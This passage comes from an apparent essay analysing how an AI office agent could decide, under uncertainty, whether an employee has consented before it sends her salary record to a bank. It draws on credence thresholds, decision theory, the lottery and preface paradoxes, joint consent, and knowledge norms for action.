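A high share of acts with consent does guarantee a slightly lower credence in most of those acts. If the share of acts with consent is at least 1 − ε², then the agent has a credence of at least 1 − ε in at least 1 − ε of its acts. Let the agent's doubt be the probability it gives to not having consent. Its average doubt is at most ε². If its doubt were greater than ε in more than a fraction ε of its acts, those acts alone would push the average above ε². For example, a share of 0.99 guarantees a credence of at least 0.9 in at least 90% of acts, and a share of 0.9999 guarantees a credence of at least 0.99 in at least 99% of them. Zamir and Moses say that such an agent "probably approximately knows" the fact.

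### What the guarantee assumes, and what 0.99 means at scale

In all of these results, credence means the true conditional probability. Zamir and Moses calculate it from the actual probabilities of the system's histories, and they don't consider an agent that is wrong about those probabilities.

A working agent has to estimate the probability of consent, and a threshold on its estimates guarantees nothing if they are too high. Suppose it reports 0.99 for a large group of replies of which only 90% are genuine. It follows its threshold rule perfectly and still sends a tenth of those records without consent. The guarantee holds for the agent's estimates only if they are well calibrated in the cases where it acts, and somebody has to measure whether they are.

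Even an agent with perfectly calibrated credences will, on average, send 100 records without consent if it sends 10,000, each at a credence of exactly 0.99. If the cases are independent, the number will usually be between 80 and 120. If one fault in the mail system causes most of the errors, there may be none for months and then several hundred at once, although the average is the same.

With a threshold of 0.99, a hundred is the highest expected number of unauthorized acts, since the rule sets only a minimum credence. By the averaging theorem, the expected number is the sum of the agent's doubts (one minus its credence) over everything it does. If it sends 9,000 of the records at a credence of 0.999 and 1,000 at 0.99, it should expect 9 + 10 = 19 unauthorized acts. For a company to expect fewer than one in 10,000, the agent's average credence has to exceed 0.9999.

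### Deriving the threshold from costs

Decision theory offers a way to choose t. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* explains it with LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read a user's e-mail and decided whether to open the calendar and draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this. The user either wants the service or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz assigns each outcome a utility and has the system act when acting has the higher expected utility.

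Only two differences between these utilities matter. For the salary record, let B be the benefit of sending it when the employee has consented, compared with not sending it. Let L be the loss from sending it when she hasn't, again compared with not sending it. If the agent's credence in consent is p, sending the record has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, and keeping it has a value of 0. Sending is at least as good if

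$$p \ge \frac{L}{L+B}.$$

Suppose a disclosure without consent is a hundred times as bad as an authorized one is good, with L = 1000 and B = 10 in the same unit. The threshold is then 1000/1010, or about 0.9901, so an agent with a credence of 0.99 is just below it. Over 10,000 acts at that credence, the benefits would total 99,000 and the losses 100,000.

Doctors have the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to a model by Pauker and Kassirer, which gives the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes this probability as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. This equals H/(H + B), which is L/(L + B) with H in place of L.

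The formula also works in reverse. LookOut let users set their own thresholds, and Horvitz points out that anyone who does so implicitly assumes something about the utilities. Setting a threshold of t means treating the loss as t/(1 − t) times the benefit. That ratio is 19 at a threshold of 0.95, 99 at 0.99, and 999 at 0.999. A designer who finds it hard to choose between 0.95 and 0.99 might find it easier to say whether an unauthorized disclosure is 19 or 99 times as bad as an authorized one is good.

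### When the agent can ask

The calculation so far leaves out the obvious alternative of asking the employee. Suppose that asking costs c, which covers the interruption and the delay, and that her answer is completely reliable. The agent sends the record if she says yes and keeps it if she says no, so asking has an expected value of pB − c. Sending the record without asking is at least as good if

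$$pB - (1-p)L \ge pB - c, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \ge 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With c = 1 and L = 1000, the threshold rises from 0.990 to 0.999. It no longer depends on B, because if she consents, the agent obtains the benefit whether or not it asks. Asking only replaces a risk of losing L with a certain loss of c.

Asking must also be better than doing nothing, which requires pB to be greater than c, or p greater than c/B. Here that means a credence above 0.1. The agent therefore has three options, as LookOut did, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and a higher one between asking and acting:

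| Credence in consent | Value of sending now | Value of asking | Value of doing nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −949.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.98 | −10.2 | 8.8 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 4.95 | 8.95 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.9995 | 9.495 | 8.995 | 0 | Send |

If an agent's rule is t = 0.99, it may send the record at a credence of 0.998, but on these figures it should ask first. Asking is worthwhile at some credences unless its disutility exceeds LB/(L + B), which is about 9.9 here, nearly the whole benefit of sending the record.

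*Value of Information* (2026) proposes a general version of this comparison for language-model agents. The agent estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for communicating, and asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive.

The burden of asking can vary. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that compete for limited human attention and can search for an answer before asking. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask, and that number grows with the fee for submitting a question. In one example, the agent asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. An office agent could similarly look for a signed form in the files before writing to the employee.

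The agent could also act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts the information from a correction as part of the value of acting. This makes sense for a draft letter, which the employee can delete. If L is only 5, the agent may act without asking at a credence of 0.8. A correction is of little use once the bank has read her salary record, so L stays high.

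This threshold also assumes that the employee's answer is reliable. Suppose a fraction e of the employees who haven't consented would still appear to answer "yes", through forgery or misfiling, and the agent acts on every "yes". Asking then prevents only a fraction 1 − e of the losses, and the threshold for sending without asking becomes 1 − c/((1 − e)L). With e = 0.02, it hardly moves from 0.999. If e is 0.9, because whoever forged the first message usually controls the mailbox, it falls to 0.99. The agent asks less often in that case only because asking is nearly useless, and its credence is no more trustworthy than before. A designer would do better to find another way of reaching the employee.

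### The objection to pricing consent

The formula L/(L + B) lets an agent act on very improbable consent if the benefit is large enough. Suppose the bank's offer expires this afternoon, so B rises from 10 to 1000. The threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.5. If B is 99,000, it falls to 0.01, and the agent may send the record although it is 99% sure that the employee hasn't agreed. The benefit doesn't have to go to the employee, either. It could go to the bank, or to a manager who wants to be done with the request. Horvitz adjusts thresholds in the same way, lowering them when the user is in a hurry, which is sensible for opening a calendar. But a right to refuse is supposed to hold even when other people would gain a lot from ignoring it.

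The option of asking weakens the objection, because the threshold 1 − c/L does not depend on B. However large the benefit, an agent that can get a quick and reliable answer should ask unless it is almost certain. But the threshold falls as the cost of delay rises. If the employee is on a long flight and waiting costs 500, the threshold is 0.5 again.

In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that a lack of authorization cannot be treated as a mere penalty that a large enough utility outweighs. In their model, the agent keeps a permission ledger, which records what it may do, with what, for what purpose and until when. The ledger is separate from the agent's beliefs, and only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal can alter it. Even a very high credence that the employee would be willing to give permission does not count as permission. If authorization is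 unknown, the agent may ask for it but may not act on the outside world. The agent weighs benefits and drawbacks only when choosing among the actions that the ledger allows.

This does rule out the worst cases. No deadline at the bank can change the ledger. But a forged reply may pass verification and make an entry wrong, so the designer still has to decide how much error to accept. Even Tang and colleagues' hard constraint includes a threshold, since it requires both permission and a probability of severe loss no greater than some tolerated ε.

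*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that every absolute prohibition runs into this difficulty. Suppose actions of a certain kind are always wrong, whatever their benefits, and a particular action has some probability of being of that kind. If any probability above 0 makes the action wrong, hardly anything is permissible. If only a probability of 1 does, the prohibition practically never applies. Huemer also rejects a threshold in between, because two actions can each be below the permitted risk but together exceed it. For consent, allowing no risk of acting without it amounts to the knowledge precondition.

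Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why it would be fine to ignore a possible promise at a credence of 0.27 that it was made, but strictly forbidden at 0.28. This isn't a problem for the formula that weighs expected gain against expected loss, because the two are equal at the threshold and a small change in credence there makes little difference. A threshold that rests on rights rather than on weighing benefits needs a different justification.

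Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the $1 ticket pays more when the coin lands heads. Tarsney treats violating an absolute duty as worse than any ordinary outcome, and fulfilling one as better than any. In the simplest case, it follows that an agent with a certainly permissible alternative should not take a risky option if the agent's credence that the option is forbidden is 0.5 or more. Tarsney can derive this without putting a figure on the option's benefit.

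For the salary record, however, a threshold of 0.5 is far too low. It protects the employee less than the cost formula does whenever L is greater than B. Tarsney also mentions Isaacs's proposal that an agent may take a morally risky option only if it knows the option is not of the forbidden kind. For an office agent that might receive forged replies, this is the same requirement as the knowledge precondition.

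Another reply is to accept the cost formula and include in L the wrong of overriding the employee, along with any embarrassment or financial harm. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central ideas of simple decision theory should not put off people who believe in duties and rights. If including the wrong raises L from 1,000 to 100,000 while B stays at 10, the threshold becomes 0.9999. Tarsney objects that using finite values in this way gives up most of what was distinctive about an ethics of duties, and a big enough B does still outweigh any finite L.

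The objection seems right about B and less convincing about L. A designer can keep B from varying with the case by fixing t in advance for each kind of disclosure, so that an urgent request from the bank must meet the same standard as any other. The agent can still weigh the downsides when deciding whether to ask. But somebody has to judge how bad an unauthorized disclosure is, since every check on consent lets some errors through and stricter checks take more time and effort.

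The errors also accumulate. An agent that sends 10,000 records at a credence of 0.99 is virtually certain to send some of them without consent, and Huemer makes the same point about courts that convict on less than certainty. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds against this objection by grounding constraints in the status of each person. On their view, the risk to each employee must be considered separately, and it stays at 1% however many colleagues the agent serves. The company that installs the agent can still foresee about a hundred disclosures without consent, and it would have to justify them to the people concerned.

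## Why thresholds fail when several consents must hold together

An agent can meet a credence threshold for every act and still be certain that one of those acts is wrong. The underlying puzzle is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Kyburg (1997), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, states it for any threshold 1 − ε, however close to 1. Take a fair lottery with 1/ε tickets (rounded up), one of which will win. Each ticket has a probability of at least 1 − ε of losing, so an agent that accepts whatever reaches the threshold accepts separately that each ticket will lose. It also accepts that one of them will win, so it has accepted a set of statements that can't all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery.

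Suppose the bank wants the salary records of 100 employees, and the office agent holds a signed consent form from each of them. The firm that runs the signing service reports that exactly one of the forms is a forgery, but it can't tell which. The agent's credence that any given form is genuine is therefore 0.99. If the threshold t is 0.99, the agent may send each record, so it sends all 100, although it is certain that one of these people never agreed.

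Under a knowledge precondition, the agent sends nothing. For each employee, the agent's local state is compatible with her form being the forged one, so the agent doesn't know that she consented. (Whether people can ordinarily know that their lottery ticket will lose is a separate dispute.) The agent also couldn't know of each of the 100 consents while knowing that one was missing, because knowledge is closed under conjunction. The drawback is that the 99 employees who did agree don't get their records sent.

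The threshold rule is also oddly sensitive to batch size. With one forgery among 99 forms, the agent's credence for each form would be 98/99, just under the 0.99 threshold, so it would send none of them.

### How far the joint credence can fall

Kyburg proves a limit on the damage that covers any number of facts, not just two. Suppose each of n facts has a probability of at least 1 − ε. They fail to hold together only if at least one of them is false. The probability of that can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, which is at most nε. Therefore

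$$P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \ge 1 - n\varepsilon.$$

The proof doesn't assume that the facts are independent. For the 100 forms, the bound is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, which is exactly the probability that all of them are genuine, so the bound can't be improved. At most, a conjunction can be as probable as its least probable part. If the facts are independent, their probabilities multiply.

| What must hold together | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
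|---|---|---|---|
| 30 consents, each at 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.545 | 0.98 |
| 5 conditions on one consent, each at 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.859 | 0.97 |

The probability that all 30 consents hold is 0.40 if errors never coincide, because there is then a 60% chance that exactly one consent is missing and no chance that two are. It is 0.98 if errors always coincide, for instance because all the replies came through one mailbox that an intruder may control. The expected number of missing consents is 0.6 in every case. The higher probability is therefore an advantage only for an action that needs all 30 consents. For employees with separate records, it means a 2% chance that the agent wrongs all of them at once.

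A single consent can also depend on several conditions holding together. Suppose an employee's consent is valid only if she sent the reply herself, it covers this record and this bank, it is still in force, she was competent to make the decision, and the disclosure was hers to permit. An agent that applies a threshold of 0.95 to each condition separately will send the record if its credence in each is 0.97, even though its credence that she validly consented may be only 0.85.

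Independence hardly matters here, since it raises the figure only to 0.859. Kyburg makes the same observation about two statistical hypotheses that a scientist rejects at the 1% level. The guaranteed probability of being right about both is 0.98, and independence adds only 0.0001. If the designer measures how often each condition holds among cases that satisfy all the earlier ones, multiplying those frequencies gives the exact probability without assuming independence. The agent needs a probability of 0.99 for each condition to guarantee 0.95 for the whole consent, and 0.998 for each to guarantee 0.99.

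### One task or thirty

Suppose the threshold t is 0.95 and a manager asks the agent to send the bank the records of 30 employees. Each employee has independently consented with probability 0.98. If the agent treats this as one action that requires all 30 consents, its credence that everyone has consented is 0.545, so it refuses. If the manager instead submits a separate request for each employee, the agent's credence is 0.98 each time, so it sends all 30 records, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

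Software that breaks a large task into steps and checks permission only at each step splits the request this way automatically, even when nobody intends to deceive.

In such cases, thresholds violate a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where the two acts interfere with each other. Huemer's example is a bomb that cutting either of two wires will defuse, but that explodes if someone cuts both. Sending one employee's record has no effect on whether her colleague consented, so the principle applies to the office agent.

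Splitting an action can also make it fail a threshold that it would pass as a whole. In another of Huemer's examples, a donor believes that producing a great work of art matters more than any amount of poverty relief, provided the probability of success is above some threshold. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a probability of producing a masterpiece slightly below the threshold. A single $20,000 gift supporting both artists passes the test, but two separate $10,000 gifts each fail it.

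A knowledge precondition avoids these problems. If the agent doesn't know of all 30 consents, there is at least one record it may not send, however the manager words the request.

### Joint consent and separate permissions

Whether the agent should have refused to send the 30 records depends on what each consent covers. Suppose the file is instead a statement of the employee's joint bank account with her husband. Every line discloses something about both of them, so sending it is permissible only if both agree. If the agent's credence in each consent is 0.97, its credence that both agree may be as low as 0.94, and it should compare that figure with t. Sending the statement one page at a time doesn't help, because every page needs both consents.

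Salary records are different, because one colleague's lack of consent makes it wrong to send his record but not anyone else's. The figure of 0.545 is then only the probability that the whole batch is free of errors. A company could hardly require that probability to be high, because if it handles thousands of records a year, it would have to stop sending them.

The batch of 100 forms with one known forgery is less paradoxical than it looks. Compare it with a batch of 100 independent consents, each with a 0.99 probability of being genuine. The probability of no unauthorized disclosure is about 0.37 for the independent batch and 0 for the batch with the known forgery. But the expected number of unauthorized disclosures is one in both, and each employee faces a 1% risk in both. A company that would send the independent batch can't object to sending the other just because one error is certain.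 It may have a better reason to investigate first, since it knows there is a forgery to find.

Suppose a disclosure, such as a table of everybody's pay, needs all 100 signatures. If the agent is certain that at least one is invalid, it knows that the disclosure is unauthorized, but a rule that checks the signatures one at a time still allows it.

Treating permissions separately can also lead to bad results, as Huemer shows with a deliberately extreme example. Suppose a rule forbids exposing any one person to more than a 10% risk of having their rights violated, but allows smaller risks when the consequences are good enough. A soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% probability of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids shooting the man but allows destroying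 the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

The office version is milder but has the same structure. If t is 0.99, the agent may not send one record when its credence in consent is 0.989, but it may send 10,000 when its credence in each consent is 0.99, even if it knows that exactly 100 of the consents are forged. Huemer also points out that risks to the same person still accumulate. If the agent discloses five of the employee's files on five separate consents, with a credence of 0.99 in each, the probability that it never wrongs her is guaranteed only to be at least 0.95.

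### Living with the inconsistency

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes the same conflict without anything like the lottery's announcement that one ticket will win. An author believes every statement in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains at least one false statement. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems rational.

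Suppose an agent's log contains 459 disclosures, each based on a consent with a probability of 0.99, and the errors are independent. The probability that at least one consent was missing is slightly above 0.99. Each entry that reads "she consented" therefore meets a threshold of 0.99, but so does the claim that at least one of these entries is false.

Some philosophers have tried to treat the two paradoxes differently. John Pollock, as Kyburg reports, blamed the lottery paradox on dependence between the tickets, because if one loses, the others become more likely to win. Kyburg replies that the paradox also arises in many real lotteries, where players choose their own numbers and the tickets are independent. For the office agent too, independence between consents changes how many it takes to produce the conflict, but doesn't prevent it.

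Makinson's own solution distinguishes the rationality of each belief from the rationality of the whole set. The example shows only that each belief is rational. He concedes the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some belief to have a rational set. The agent would likewise have to strike out an entry in its log, but it has no better reason to choose one entry than any other.

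Kyburg prefers to leave the set inconsistent and restrict what the agent may infer from it by giving up closure under conjunction. Scientists already accept such inconsistency, since they can be confident that each of a thousand measurements is accurate to within three standard deviations and equally confident that at least one isn't. No single accepted statement is self-contradictory, because a contradiction has probability 0. The agent may still draw any conclusion that follows from one accepted statement, but it may accept a conclusion that needs k statements only at the lower level of 1 − kε.

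This is a sound way to reason about consent, but the agent must record the probability of each consent, not just a "yes", because it needs those probabilities when two consents must hold together. Kyburg also ties acceptance to the stakes. An agent can accept a fact with probability 0.99 when the harm of being wrong is up to about 100 times the benefit of being right, but for a conjunction of two such facts the limit falls to about 50 times. So if an unauthorized disclosure is 80 times as bad as an authorized one is good, the agent may treat the employee's consent and her husband's as settled individually, but not together. It also has to accept that one request for 30 records and 30 requests for one record can get different answers.

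### Rules that let the agent combine what it accepts

A designer may want the agent to combine accepted facts freely, as ordinary software does. But if the agent accepts each of 30 employees' consents at a probability of 0.98 and combines them, it accepts that all 30 agreed, which may have a probability of 0.40. To keep free combination and avoid this result, the agent must refuse to accept some facts that reach the threshold.

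The simplest method is to accept facts one at a time, as long as each is consistent with those already accepted. Kyburg objects that the result depends on the order. An agent that goes through the 100 forms alphabetically accepts the first 99 and concludes that the last employee's form is the forgery. A proposal by Keith Lehrer has a similar flaw when the forms differ slightly in quality. The agent can accept them as genuine one by one, starting with the best, and conclude that the worst is the forgery, though the probability of this may be barely above 1%.

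Teng (1996), in *Possible World Partition Sequences*, recalculates each probability on the assumption that everything accepted so far is true. In one example, with 100 lottery tickets and a threshold of 98/99, the agent can accept that any two tickets will lose. The probability that a third will also lose is then 97/98, which is below the threshold. With the forms and a threshold of 0.99, the agent would send one record. The result is consistent and the risk stays at 1%, but the agent has no better evidence for the form it happened to open first than for any other employee's form.

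With a threshold of 1, if each of finitely many facts meets the threshold, so does their conjunction. But if forgery has any positive probability, the agent never sends anything, just as under the knowledge precondition.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has proposed a less drastic rule. In *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, Leitgeb calls a claim X stable, for a threshold r, if

$$P(X \mid Y) > r \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ that is compatible with } X \text{ and has positive probability.}$$

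A claim X is stable if its probability stays above r whatever the agent might learn, short of something that rules X out. On this theory the agent accepts a stable claim and everything that follows from it, so it can combine accepted facts freely. But in the case of the 100 forms, it accepts none of the consents. It can't accept that form 1 is genuine, for example, because it might learn that the forgery is either form 1 or form 2, which would reduce the probability that form 1 is genuine to 1/2. The same argument applies to every claim that is true in some of the 100 situations and false in others.

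With the joint account, stability has a stranger effect. Suppose the employee and her husband have each consented with a probability of 0.97, independently. The four situations then have these weights:

| Who has consented | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9409 |
| Only the employee | 0.0291 |
| Only her husband | 0.0291 |
| Neither | 0.0009 |

With r at 0.95, "both consented" isn't stable, since its probability is already too low. "She consented" isn't stable either, because its probability would fall to 1/2 if the agent learned that exactly one of them had agreed. The strongest claim the agent may accept is that at least one of them consented. Yet if the model left the husband out, her consent would have a probability of 0.97, and the agent could accept it. It is a serious drawback in a rule about her permission that whether the agent may send her own salary record would depend on whether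 its model also covers his consent to something else.

Douven and Rott's *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs* measures how restrictive stability is by picking probability distributions at random and counting how often each rule lets the agent accept anything uncertain. With four situations and a threshold of 0.9, the ordinary threshold rule lets it do so for 78% of distributions and the stability rule for 16%. At 0.99, the figures are 11.5% and 1.4%. Going from three situations to four makes the ordinary rule more permissive and the stability rule less permissive. An office's probabilities aren't random, and a good consent process puts most of the probability on one situation, which helps. But the example of the couple shows that even credences of 0.97 can fail.

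Douven and Rott also examine a rule by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly that errs in the opposite direction. The agent discards every situation whose probability is less than a certain fraction of the most probable one's, and accepts whatever is true in all the rest. In Douven and Rott's version, the fraction is (1 − t)/t, or about 0.053 for a threshold of 0.95. With the 30 independent consents at 0.98, the most probable situation is that everyone agreed, at 0.545. A situation in which only one particular employee didn't agree is about 0.02 times as probable, and situations with more refusals are even less probable. The agent discards them all and accepts that everyone consented, at a probability of 0.545. With 200 employees it would still accept this, at a probability below 0.02, so the rule is useless as a safeguard for a disclosure that needs every consent.

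### When an ordinary threshold is already safe to combine

For some probability distributions, the ordinary threshold rule accepts every conjunction of the claims it accepts. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) give the exact conditions in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, for finitely many situations with positive probability. A threshold above 1/2 has this property if and only if there is a strongest accepted claim, from which all the other accepted claims follow, and each situation in which it is true is more probable than all the situations in which it is false combined. If the strongest claim is true in n situations, its probability must exceed n/(n + 1). For 50 situations, that is above 0.98.

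Flaminio and colleagues also show when any such threshold below 1 exists, leaving aside those so high that the agent accepts nothing uncertain. There must be at least one step, their term for a situation that has lighter ones below it and outweighs all of them combined. In one of their examples the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. There is a step at 0.6, because the others add up to 0.4, and another at 0.3, because the lighter two add up to 0.1. The corresponding thresholds are 0.6 and 0.9. The 100 forms have equal weights and therefore no step, so no value of t would let the agent accept some of the consents and combine them safely.

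For the couple, any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.9409 is safe, and the agent accepts that both consented. Any threshold above 0.9709 is also safe, but the agent doesn't accept that either did. Between these values, for example at 0.95, the agent accepts some claims whose conjunction falls below the threshold. A small change in the evidence shifts this unsafe range, so a designer can't choose t once and rely on it to stay safe.

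The agent could revise its probabilities instead. Flaminio and colleagues describe a method in which an agent that learns a claim raises that claim's probability just enough to reach the threshold and changes its other probabilities as little as possible. If the agent learns that both spouses consented, its credence that both did rises from 0.9409 to 0.95, and it may then combine the claims it accepts. This makes sense if the agent has received new information. But if it revises merely to make its beliefs fit together, it raises its credence in the couple's consent to the threshold without hearing from either spouse.

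### Thresholds on the whole action and shared error budgets

The most direct repair for joint consent is to apply the threshold t to the joint probability of everything a disclosure requires. The agent may send the couple's statement only if the probability that both consented and that every condition is satisfied for both is at least t. The specification must define which consents belong together, so that nobody can change the answer by rewording the request.

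To apply a threshold to all the consents together, the agent needs their joint probability, which depends on how errors are connected. For example, someone has to find out whether the husband's reply came from the same mailbox as his wife's. An agent that has only the separate credences must fall back on Kyburg's bound, which requires a credence of about 0.9997 in each of 30 equally credible consents to guarantee a joint probability of 0.99. A joint threshold is also far too strict for separate permissions, since one doubtful employee could hold up 29 others whose consent is clear.

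A designer can also limit the agent's total error and let the agent decide how to divide it among its inferences. In *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning*, Buntine (1991) builds a logic in which every uncertain inference has an upper bound on its error, and the bound for a conclusion is the sum of the bounds for its premises. In a lottery with a million participants, if the agent infers of each person that they won't win, with an error of at most ε, then its inference that nobody will win has an error of up to 1,000,000ε. When ε is one in a million, the bound is 1 and the conclusion is worthless. Buntine warns that a version of the logic without the numbers would be potentially unsafe because it couldn't track error.

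Suppose the office agent has a daily risk budget of 0.05 for salary records, and each disclosure uses up one minus the agent's credence that it has consent. At a credence of 0.98, each disclosure uses 0.02, so the agent can send two records before it must stop or obtain better evidence. This keeps the probability of any unauthorized disclosure that day at or below 0.05. The agent gains nothing by splitting a task, because the amounts used always add up to at least the probability that some disclosure in the whole task is unauthorized.

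When the budget limits a long series of acts, however, it runs into the difficulties Huemer raises for courts. Even if each conviction carried only a thousandth of the permitted risk, a country with millions of trials would soon have to stop convicting anyone. If each jury had its own budget, a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger evidence in its next trial than a new jury would. In the office, the agent could refuse an employee who asks at five o'clock even though her consent is as clear as that of a colleague who asked at nine, and installing a second copy of the agent would double the budget.

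An error budget works better inside a single disclosure, where all the conditions have to hold together. If the designer allows a total error of 0.01 for one consent, the five conditions don't have to share it equally. Identity is hard to check by e-mail, so it might get 0.006, while scope, currency, competence and authority get 0.001 each. Kyburg's bound then guarantees a joint credence of at least 0.99, however the errors are related.

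## High credence that falls short of knowledge

A credence threshold can leave an employee who refuses consent with no protection, even when the disclosure needs only one person's consent and the agent's credence is perfectly calibrated. Whether this happens depends on where the credence comes from.

### A base rate and a "yes"

Suppose the bank asks for the records of 1,000 employees, and releasing each record requires only that employee's consent. In this company 97% of employees agree to such requests, so 970 of them consent and 30 refuse. The threshold t is 0.95.

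One office agent contacts nobody. It relies on the base rate, which is the share of similar cases in which people consent. Its credence is 0.97 for every employee, so it sends all 1,000 records. Another agent writes to each employee and sends her record only if a "yes" comes back. As in the earlier example, a "yes" arrives in 98% of cases with consent and 2% of cases without. After a "yes", this agent's credence is

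$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.98}{0.97 \times 0.98 + 0.03 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.9506}{0.9512} \approx 0.9994.$$

If no "yes" arrives, its credence drops to about 0.40 and it keeps the record.

| Average for 1,000 employees | Agent using the base rate | Agent that asks |
|---|---|---|
| Records sent with consent | 970 | 950.6 |
| Records sent without consent | 30 | 0.6 |
| Records withheld despite consent | 0 | 19.4 |
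| Credence when sending | 0.97 | 0.9994 |
| Override rate | 100% | 2% |

Both agents obey the threshold rule, but they differ in their override rate, which is the probability that an agent acts given that consent is absent. The agent using the base rate overrides every refusal, while the agent that asks overrides one in fifty.

A threshold of 0.99 would stop the base-rate agent in this company. It wouldn't in a company where 995 of every 1,000 employees consent, and there the agent would override all five refusals. (An agent whose users approve nearly every permission prompt could find a base rate like this in its own log.)

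The general relation follows from Zamir and Moses's averaging theorem, by which an agent that follows the threshold rule has consent for at least a share t of its acts. Let r be the base rate, a the probability that the agent acts when there is consent, and o the override rate. Then

$$\frac{ra}{ra + (1-r)o} \ge t, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad o \le a \cdot \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

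If an agent always acts when there is consent, then a = 1. When r is at least t, the right-hand side is at least 1, and the threshold doesn't limit the override rate. When r is lower, the threshold does limit it, but an employee who refuses has less protection the more of her colleagues consent. With t at 0.99, the override rate can't exceed about 1% when half the employees consent, but it can reach 33% when 97% do.

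An agent can get close to that 33% through an ordinary procedure. Suppose it announces by e-mail that it will send each employee's records on Friday unless that employee objects, and nine of the 30 who refuse overlook the message. Of the 979 employees who stay silent, 970 consent, so the agent's credence that a silent employee consents is 0.991. This exceeds a threshold of 0.99, but if the agent acts on it, it overrides 30% of the refusals.

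A designer could hold the override rate to 2% with a threshold, but would have to reset the threshold whenever the base rate changed. It would need to be about 0.9994 in the company where 97% consent, and 0.99998 in one where 99.9% do. The agent that asks has an override rate of 2% in both companies, because that rate depends only on how often the agent gets a "yes" when someone has refused.

This also complicates the defence of thresholds by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, who consider the risk to each person separately. The base-rate agent exposes each employee to a 3% risk, but only relative to what the agent knows. An employee who has decided to refuse knows more, and relative to what she knows, her risk is the override rate, which is 100%.

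### The argument for acting only on what one knows

One natural complaint about the base-rate agent is that it doesn't know that any particular employee agreed. "Know" has its everyday sense here, which is looser than the formal one. People say they know a colleague agreed if she wrote back to say so, even though somebody could have forged her reply, but not if their only evidence is that 97% of people agree.

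Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, defend a principle that would support the complaint: a person may treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Their main example is a lottery, this time with a single ticket and no conjunction of claims. The lottery has 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000. Somebody offers the owner of one ticket a cent for it, and the owner reasons: "I will lose, so if I keep the ticket I will get nothing. If I sell it I will get a cent. So I ought to sell." The argument from this case goes as follows:

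1. This is bad reasoning.
2. The fault lies in relying on "I will lose", because the rest follows. If the ticket is going to lose, a cent is better than nothing.
3. The fault isn't that "I will lose" is improbable or false. Its probability is 0.9999, and it may well be true.
4. The owner doesn't know that the ticket will lose.
5. The best explanation of the fault is that nobody should rely on something they don't know.

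Step 5 is an inference to the best explanation, so it needs support from other cases. Hawthorne and Stanley offer several, and their examples of conditional orders come closest to the office agent's case. A prison guard has orders to shoot a prisoner if and only if the prisoner is trying to escape. If he shoots on a hunch, people will blame him even if the prisoner was trying to escape. A master chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. An assistant who takes it out without knowing whether it is done looks incompetent, however the cake turns out. The office agent's order, "Send the record if she consents," has the same form.

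In *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, Hill and Schechter reject step 5 because the ticket's expected value of 50 cents is enough to explain why its owner shouldn't sell it for one cent. They also describe cases in which people properly rely on the kind of premise that the principle excludes. Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wonders whether to allow for his lottery ticket. His friend Jerry tells him to forget it, since they both know he isn't going to win. Jerry's advice is sensible because allowing for the ticket would make the calculation longer without changing the result. In another case, Jane plans a day at the beach because a weather site forecasts sunshine. If it rains, she was unlucky, but nobody would say she reasoned badly.

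Hawthorne and Stanley say that in cases like Jane's, she breaks the rule but has a good excuse. This answer is more convincing, and seems less ad hoc, when the mistake harms someone else. In one of their examples, Hannah's husband Mordechai goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries, and then he returns from captivity. He may still complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing that he had died, and her justified belief needn't satisfy him. An employee could make the same complaint about an agent that sent her record to the bank against her wishes, even if it had excellent statistical evidence that she would consent.

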